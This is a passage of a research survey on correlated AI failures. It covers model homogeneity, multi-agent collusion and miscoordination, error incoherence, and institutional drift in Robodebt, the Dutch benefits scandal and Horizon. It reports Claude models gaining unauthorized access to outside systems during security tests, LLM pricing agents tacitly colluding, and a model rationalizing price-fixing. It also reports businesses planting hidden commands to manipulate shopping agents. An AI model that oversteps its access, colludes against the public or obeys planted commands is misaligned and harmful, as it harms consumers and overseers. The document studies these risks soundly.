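Different models also give similar responses to requests that have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and had each model respond to each one 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Software scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. On average, responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

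Responses to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, but they are a poor baseline for these scores because any two advertisements for the same phone case share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas clearly differ. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found therefore comes from answering the same request.

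Some of the similarity remains unexplained. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, but the pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. However, time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried, and they could make responses more varied by changing the instructions.

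Neither study compared the models with people, so we can't tell from them whether people would have been more original. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, which found that people's responses differed from each other much more than the models' did. If that holds widely, heavy use of AI could narrow what people write even if they use different products. But a preference for river metaphors is weak evidence about correlated failure, because models that write similar slogans wouldn't necessarily make the same dangerous mistake.

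### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

All these tests compare models that work separately. An AI *agent*, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, can also cause trouble through its dealings with other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the possible failures into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have compatible goals but fail to achieve them together, like two drivers who swerve the same way to avoid a crash.
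- **Conflict:** agents have competing goals and harm each other or the people they represent.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate at someone else's expense, such as sellers who keep prices high.

None of these requires an agent that resists shutdown or seeks power. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies ways to govern collusion among language-model agents in simulated markets, notes that collusion and correlated failures can occur even if every agent follows its own local rules. Testing each agent alone could therefore miss them.

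### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Some of the most detailed experimental evidence is on collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars, and didn't mention that the rival was also a computer. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see prices from the last 100 rounds and leave notes for themselves.

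Each product costs $1 to make in the basic version. If the firms charge p1 and p2, the first firm sells:

q1 = 100 × e^(4(2−p1)) / (e^(4(2−p1)) + e^(4(2−p2)) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
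| Both charge the price that maximizes their total profit, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| The first firm undercuts at $1.66 and the second stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

If both firms charge $1.92, either could gain about $7 in the next round by undercutting the other. But if that pushed both firms down to the competitive price, the firm that undercut first would lose about $12 in every later round. So high prices can last without any agreement, as long as each firm expects the other to retaliate.

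In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that the agent should focus on profit, and the second noted that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but they were substantially higher with the first, where total profits came close to the maximum. An owner could therefore raise prices by using instructions that look harmless.

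The agents' notes offer a partial explanation for the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all were about avoiding one. The researchers returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising against price wars and let it set a new price. The agent charged substantially more than before. Written concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, although explicit mentions were too rare to show that it was the main cause.

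The results held when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made demand unequal or used different kinds of agents for the two firms. They also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents in a different kind of market, where they decided how much of several products to make, divided the market between them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business evaluation, though it had earlier called the practice unethical.

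High prices are not a catastrophe, and simulated markets leave out much of what limits prices in practice, such as new competitors and antitrust lawsuits. The experiments are more useful as support for one step in the argument for gradual disempowerment, which is that two systems can each follow an ordinary instruction from their owner and together harm the public, though nobody asked for that. Critch made a similar claim about his production web, but in his story it would hardly matter if one company changed its software, whereas in these experiments a few words in the instructions made a large difference.

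### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Language models may have learned about price wars from their training text. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies simpler programs that read no text. These programs use *reinforcement learning*, trying different actions and gradually favoring the ones that have produced better results.

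In the simulation, several trading programs with private information about an asset's value learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. Market prices also became less efficient, meaning that they reflected the programs' information less well. Each program has a reason to trade cautiously, because a large order would reveal some of its information and move the price. But competition should push the programs to trade more aggressively, since any profit that one leaves behind may go to another.

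This happened in two ways. In some cases, the programs learned to punish any program that traded too aggressively. In others, according to Fair Observer's summary of the research, the programs shared learning biases. For example, if a few unlucky losses teach every program to avoid large trades, all of them will trade less aggressively even if none is responding to the others.

Shared biases can therefore look like collusion. An authority that looked only for threats and punishments would miss them, and replacing some of the programs with ones that learn differently might work better. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to using the word "collusion" when there is no agreement. His point matters for deciding who has broken the law, but other investors lose money with or without an agreement.

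### A marketplace run by agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. The customers wanted meals or building work that met specific requirements, such as outdoor seating. Their agents searched for businesses, asked questions, compared offers and paid.

A customer's benefit from a purchase was:

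benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If a meal cost $10 on average, a suitable one was worth $20, so buying it for $9 would give a benefit of $11, while buying an unsuitable one for $8 would give a loss of $8.

When the system showed customers' agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. They did much worse when they had to search for themselves and the search returned more options. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. They also strongly favored the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave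 a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

This is closest to miscoordination, since customers and suitable businesses both wanted a sale but often failed to trade with each other. It could also change how businesses behave. If most customers' agents took the first offer, a restaurant would gain more from answering faster than from cooking better, even though no customer wanted that.

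The marketplace also allowed for conflict. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' software with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden commands, and found that models were vulnerable. A business agent that uses these tactics may be following its owner's instructions correctly.

The customers, businesses and products were all artificial, and the agents had no reviews or refunds to rely on. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design choices and the limits of the models they used caused some of the problems. Newer models are much more capable, so the exact losses are probably out of date. Fish and colleagues' result with GPT-5.2 suggests that greater capability won't remove every such problem, since agents that are better at maximizing profit may also be better at keeping prices high.

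### Do AI mistakes point in one direction?

A model that makes mistakes may be consistently pursuing the wrong thing, or it may just be unpredictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target. Variance is how much the attempts differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

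incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a shop should order 100 loaves of bread a day, and three AI systems place the orders:

| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 98 or 114, equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The systems have the same average squared error but fail in different ways. The first misses in the same direction every time, like the system in the maximizer template.

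Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their version of the formula suits multiple-choice answers, and other versions gave similar results.

The clearest finding was that variance accounted for a larger share of models' error on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were more incoherent but were correct about as often. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of staying on.

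Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, and that trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a mathematical optimum. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

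Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained into the system. They give the example of an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model may then pursue it more consistently, and bias would account for most of the error.

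### Why incoherence is a poor forecast

In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects that incoherence measures only the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a better model reduces bias² from 40 to 5 and variance from 60 to 20, incoherence rises from 60 to 80 percent even though total error falls from 100 to 25. A very capable system could therefore have a high incoherence score and still pursue a harmful goal effectively, because the score describes only the few errors it still makes.

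The post also argues that little can be inferred about superintelligent models from small ones, and that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that trends measured in small models often continue in large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. He added that two of the three main comparisons linked greater intelligence with more incoherence. However, one of those two was a survey of opinions about which beings and organizations seem intelligent and coherent, which is weak evidence about AI. The researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They now call the measure "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

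The finding about length may also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the questions, not from the models becoming less coherent as they reason for longer.

Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, so their method can't easily detect a hidden goal. It might miss a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested made many inconsistent mistakes on long tasks. They are much weaker evidence that future systems won't pursue harmful goals, and they don't measure how much damage an inconsistent mistake would do.

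### Why variable errors cancel and shared ones don't

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. For n independent attempts by the same model, the error of the average is:

error = bias² + variance / n

The system that orders 98 or 114 loaves has an error of 100 on a single attempt. If the shop averages 16 attempts, the error falls to 36 + 64/16 = 40. Averaging more attempts cannot bring it below 36, because the average order is still six loaves too high. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

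Something similar happens when many separate copies act at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each need 100 loaves. If each shop's system orders 90 or 110 at random, most of the mistakes offset each other, and the total is typically off by about 316 loaves out of 100,000. If every system orders 110, the total is 10,000 loaves too high. Each shop is off by ten loaves in both cases, but their bakery could easily cope with only the first. Using systems from several vendors would help if some ordered too many loaves and others too few. If the systems have all learned the same mistake, averaging won't remove it, just as it doesn't remove a single model's bias.

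Cancellation has limits even for random errors. It helps the bakery but not the individual shops, which still have the wrong amount of bread. Some mistakes also have no opposite. If one copy deletes a patient's records, another copy can't make up for it by deleting too few. For such mistakes, more copies mean more accidents, though independent accidents are spread out, which gives people a better chance to repair the damage. Averaging several attempts is also impractical for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, because the first attempt is already final.

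Reckless behavior is less likely to cancel out across agents if it comes from a tendency that every copy of a model shares. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that the models had been reckless in narrowly pursuing their assigned tasks, and found no evidence that they had goals beyond those tasks or that agents had coordinated with each other.

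## Cases of public institutions that handed decisions to automated systems

An automated system doesn't need a language model to repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government applied one faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients and billed many of them for debts they didn't owe. Official inquiries into that scheme and into scandals in the Netherlands and Britain are some of the best evidence of how institutions drift from their purpose as they delegate decisions.

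### How delegation can change an institution

Imagine a welfare office whose purpose is to pay people the right amount. Drift could happen in five steps:

1. The office delegates a task to software, such as checking whether people reported their income correctly.
2. A number takes the place of the purpose. Managers can count the money they recover each week but can't easily count the people they paid correctly, so they run the office on the first figure.
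3. Staff lose the skill and standing to overrule the system. New employees never learn to work out a case by hand, and anyone who disagrees with the computer has to explain why.
4. Appeals weaken. Claimants can't tell how the office reached its result, so they don't know what to dispute.
5. The office defends the system's output, because admitting one error would cast doubt on thousands of other decisions.

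The steps reinforce each other. If few appeals succeed, for instance, the system looks accurate, and managers have a reason to delegate more.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that the loss of skill could spread to a whole society, even if AI acted in everyone's best interests. People would hand over decisions because the machine made better ones, and institutions would then come to prefer the machine's judgment to theirs. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who can't. His argument is philosophical, and the three scandals test only the part about institutions.

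### Discretion and automation bias

*Discretion* is an official's freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular person. A caseworker with discretion can overlook a mistake when she sees that an applicant misread a question, but she can also favor applicants she likes. The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers move discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. For example, a programmer's decision about how to treat a missing payslip applies to every applicant.

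Officials may also keep the right to overrule a computer but hardly ever use it. One possible reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite evidence against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They measured whether people followed a prediction from an algorithm more closely than an equivalent one from a human expert when other information gave them reason to doubt it. The civil servants did not defer more to the algorithm. Recent news of the childcare benefits scandal may have made them more cautious, but the two earlier experiments, with 1,509 other people, also found no automation bias.

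Automation bias may still matter in a busy office, where checking takes time and colleagues also rely on the computer. But the experiment is a reason to look beyond individual psychology and examine what happens to employees and citizens who disagree with a system.

### Robodebt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid them over a much longer period. When the two records disagreed, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services used to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. In 2015, the government approved a plan, later known as Robodebt, to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, mostly without staff. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report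 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The department told people to explain the difference online. If they didn't respond, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread their pay evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. If her employer has listed the pay against the full year, the software divides it by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, and the department demands money back, often with a 10 percent penalty.

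Several design choices made this outcome more likely. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to push people online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses that were years old. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 76 percent of those in the online system. In testimony reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), a witness said officials had explained that the computer was making the decisions and that nobody could override it.

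News reports about wrong debts appeared within months of the full launch in September 2016, but each official check failed to stop the scheme:

- Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that it was legal.
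- A tribunal canceled individual debts because averaging proved nothing. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish the decisions.
- An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. The government left the advice in draft.

Two recipients sued in the Federal Court in 2019, which led the government to stop relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimates that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028.

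The software is only part of the reason the scheme lasted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The government had also promised large savings, which gave officials a strong reason not to examine the debts closely.

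### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2004, the Council of State, an advisory body, recommended a clause allowing the Dutch tax administration to depart from its benefit rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet effectively argued that the benefits office should operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

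From 2013, the office used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored new ones on several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and selected suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. The data protection authority found that the model processed data in a discriminatory way between at least March 2016 and October 2018. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that discrimination was part of the design from the start.

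A check could ruin a family because of the rules officials applied afterwards. If parents had not paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office could cancel their allowance and reclaim all of it. For example, a family that had received €9,000 and missed €200 of its own share could owe the full €9,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, so this family would have to pay €375 a month for two years. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their car or home. The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare provider, without first investigating each parent.

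This case shows the second step of drift unusually clearly. In 2013, the tax administration arranged €25 million in funding for extra checks and had to earn the money back every year by cutting incorrect payments. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry, concluded that such arrangements gave officials an incentive to look for fraud "even where none existed".

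The National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about harsh fraud policy since 2010, and in 2017 he reported on the treatment of 232 families, which a new minister took for an isolated case. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, by which time pressure from parents, reporters and members of parliament had made the affair a national issue. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

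The number of victims is in dispute. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The finance ministry neither confirmed nor explicitly denied this.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the algorithm. The first inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however officials chose whom to check. At a hearing reported in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), one speaker insisted that the decisions were not automated and that someone had made them on purpose. The case is better evidence about what happens when an institution applies rules mechanically than about machine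 learning.

### The Post Office and Horizon

British postmasters run their branches under contract with the government-owned Post Office. From 1999, the Post Office moved the branches' accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office relied on Horizon to determine whether money was missing and demanded that postmasters make up the shortfalls. In England and Wales, it also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

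Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that senior Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, that it could make such errors, but that the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Postmasters had great difficulty proving that Horizon was wrong. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, since a theft conviction was more likely to mean prison. Each wrongful prosecution that ended in a guilty plea would have made Horizon look more reliable and the Post Office look right.

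Williams estimates that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted based on Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to the scandal. Williams thinks there is a real possibility that they are connected, but he had no power to make a definitive finding.

Complaints began almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and in 2019 about 555 claimants won a lawsuit in which the judge accepted their main arguments. Most convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused a public outcry. Parliament quashed hundreds of them by law that May. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) says claimants have since faced a slow and adversarial process. Branches still use a later version of Horizon, and Williams warns that it may be less robust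 than he had assumed.

### Early warnings and late corrections

None of these systems was advanced AI. Horizon was accounting software, and the Dutch model only chose which applications to check. Robodebt followed fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of it as "extremely rigid". In each case, someone had also pointed out a serious weakness before the launch:

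| Case | Warning before launch | Launch | Correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law | 2015 | 2019 | Lawsuits by two recipients |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The Council of State asked for a hardship clause | 2005 | 2019 | Parents, the Ombudsman, reporters and members of parliament, then a court ruling |
| Horizon | Fujitsu employees found that it could show false losses | 1999 | 2019 | A lawsuit by about 555 people |

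Better error detection would therefore have helped less than one might expect, because it was harder to get the institution to act on what some of its own people knew.

These are also only the cases that came to light, so we can't infer from them how many similar mistakes remain undiscovered, or that such mistakes are always corrected eventually. The people who forced the corrections were mostly outsiders, and they succeeded because judges could rule against the state and ministers still had to answer to voters, a dependence that AI might weaken.

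### Which correctives would weaken if they used AI?

Insiders might be the first safeguard lost, because a department that replaced its lawyers and caseworkers with AI would have fewer people who could object, leak a document or testify years later. In 2017 a government lawyer wrote an opinion supporting income averaging, under pressure according to the royal commission. An AI adviser might be harder to intimidate because it has no career to protect, but officials could rephrase the question until they got the answer they wanted and delete the earlier attempts.

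Courts and tribunals are useful because they can disagree with the agency. They could become less likely to do so if they used similar models to the agency's, since tests have found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer. A tribunal might also rely on AI summaries of files that the agency had prepared. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt had a similar problem with summaries written by people, because officials misled him about the legal advice.

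Parliaments also depend on information that can be flawed. Dutch ministries repeatedly gave the House of Representatives information that was incomplete, inaccurate or late, and an AI summary of those records would have the same gaps and errors. The second Dutch inquiry also found that legislators and journalists had pushed for the tough fraud policy in the first place, which is a reason not to treat them purely as a remedy.

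AI could help investigative reporters by searching thousands of tribunal decisions for patterns that no single claimant would notice, provided that the tribunal published them. It could also help claimants, since many Robodebt recipients couldn't understand how the department had calculated their debts. But if agencies received many AI-written appeals, they might use AI to answer them. People could then complain more easily without any official giving their complaints more attention.

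Victims' own knowledge would be the hardest check to replace. A recipient knew that she had no job in March, and a postmaster knew that he hadn't taken the money, without relying on the system they were disputing. That knowledge would count for less if no one accepted any records except the system's own.

### What governments now delegate to language models

Governments have begun to use language models for tasks closer to the center of power than calculating debts.

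**Drafting rules.** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and amend its laws. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The British government has built a tool called Consult, which now uses a model to sort some of the public's responses to proposed policies into themes for the officials who are supposed to consider them.

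In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. Clinicians must review refusals. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, an incentive similar to the Dutch arrangement of 2013. Older kinds of algorithm also remain in use. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported Amnesty International's warning that Danish fraud-detection systems expose welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination.

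Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The following month, Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public contracts free of corruption.

**Courts.** Reuters reported in October 2025 that two US federal judges had acknowledged members of their staff used AI to help draft rulings that contained errors. The judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes.

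These reports show that governments are adopting the technology, but not that their institutions have drifted. Testing for drift would require data on how often officials reject a model's draft or recommendation, and whether that rate falls as they get used to the model.

An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes current Australian programs in which a reviewer who finds fault with an automated assessment cannot overrule it and can only order another, which the system again decides. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended clear routes of appeal, published algorithms and a body to audit automated decisions. According to the opinion piece, none of this has happened, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out other recommendations, on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The legal scholar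 Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

### A model of officials losing the ability to object

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how long governments would have to reverse this kind of change. *Policy myopia* is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower but more serious problems. In Sahoo's account, AI-run media make each crisis more gripping, and governments delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. Experts on prevention leave or move to emergency work. Officials eventually lose the ability to challenge the AI's recommendations, and the values built into it become hard to change.

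The central equation is:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

C is the institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, and D is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation. Sahoo sets δ, the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, at 0.08 a year, and α, the additional rate of loss that applies only when capacity goes unused, at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything and never practiced would therefore lose 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year and have about 6 percent left after 15 years. In Sahoo's main simulation, the institution reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and with other settings it takes 8 to 50 years.

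Capacity in this equation can never rise, so the decline looks irreversible at every setting. If an institution could also regain 5 percent of its missing capacity each year by hiring and training people, then with the same losses, capacity would level off at about 23 percent instead of approaching zero. Real institutions do sometimes rebuild. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

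The evidence behind the numbers is also weak. Sahoo reports that US spending on prevention fell by 39 percent between 2007 and 2024, but AI systems didn't set those budgets. The paper also equates $150 billion of prevention spending with about 86 percent of total federal spending, which was in the trillions. It claims that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, but it cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, studied short-term memory rather than skills and found no decay over time.

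The 15-to-20-year forecast deserves little weight. Some of Sahoo's suggestions for what to measure are more useful, such as how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to object can make a system look accountable even if objections almost never succeed. In a milder version of this, Robodebt's tribunal could cancel a debt, but the department kept using the rule that had produced it.

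### The case for automating

Human administration can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, and automation may improve it. Several submissions in the committee report on barnoldlaw's blog argued that automated tools can improve the quality and efficiency of decisions if people can seek review and find out how the government uses their data. Software can also apply the same rule to everyone and reduce the opportunities for bribery, although the people who write the rule or control the data could still be bribed.

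The Dutch scandal partly supports this view. Until 2011, the benefits office had such poor computer systems that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. A family could therefore repeat an innocent mistake for years and then owe all the money at once. A system that caught the mistake in the first month would have spared the family most of the debt, even under the same harsh rules.

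The compensation program also shows that officials can defend a bad process without any algorithm. According to NRC's sources, the tax administration had records of letters warning many parents that their payments would stop, but politicians blocked the use of those records because they feared seeming to treat parents unfairly again. If the sources are right, an institution trying to make up for years of excessive suspicion became too trusting.

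Another advantage of a fixed rule is that a court can strike it down for everyone at once. When the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt, it undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone. If thousands of caseworkers had each guessed at people's incomes, the victims might have had to prove thousands of separate errors. Language models could handle unusual cases more flexibly than Robodebt did, but they may lose some of this advantage because their mistakes can vary from one attempt to the next, which would leave a court with no single rule to strike down.

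## Cases of shared failure in markets and infrastructure

Robodebt caused harm over four years. Other automated systems have failed much faster, and some have harmed people who had never dealt with the organization at fault. Two such failures hit the US stock market, in 2010 and 2012, and a third crashed computers around the world in 2024. None involved a language model, but each shows a way AI could cause many organizations to fail together.

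### How one failure becomes many

A failure can spread through a shared supplier, as in the ten-firm example, even if the supplier's customers have no dealings with each other.

Failure can also spread between organizations that react to the same signal in the same way. Suppose every 1 percent fall in share prices leads investment funds to sell enough to push prices down another 0.5 percent. An initial fall of 1 percent then grows to a total of 2 percent, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If more funds adopt the same rule and each 1 percent fall causes a further fall of 0.9 percent, the total grows to 10 percent. If the further fall is 1 percent or more, prices keep falling until something else stops them.

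The harm depends partly on how fast the software acts, since a program can make thousands of mistakes before anyone reads the first error message. It also depends on whether people can do the work by hand while the software is down. A hospital will lose time if it has to switch to paper charts, but it may have to turn patients away if it has no charts or no nurses who know how to use them.

### The flash crash of 2010

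On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a joint report by the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The regulators traced the crash to one large order. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

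The company's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume rises to 50,000, it sells 4,500, though no new buyers have arrived. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

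An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because lower prices had triggered automatic sell orders from small investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry association, reports that about $1 trillion in market value disappeared at one point, although over 98 percent of shares traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

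A market can break down while its most active programs behave as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the relationship between prices and the holdings of high-frequency traders, whose programs may hold an asset for only seconds, didn't change during the crash. These traders even bought as prices fell. But they and the other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sell order for 75,000.

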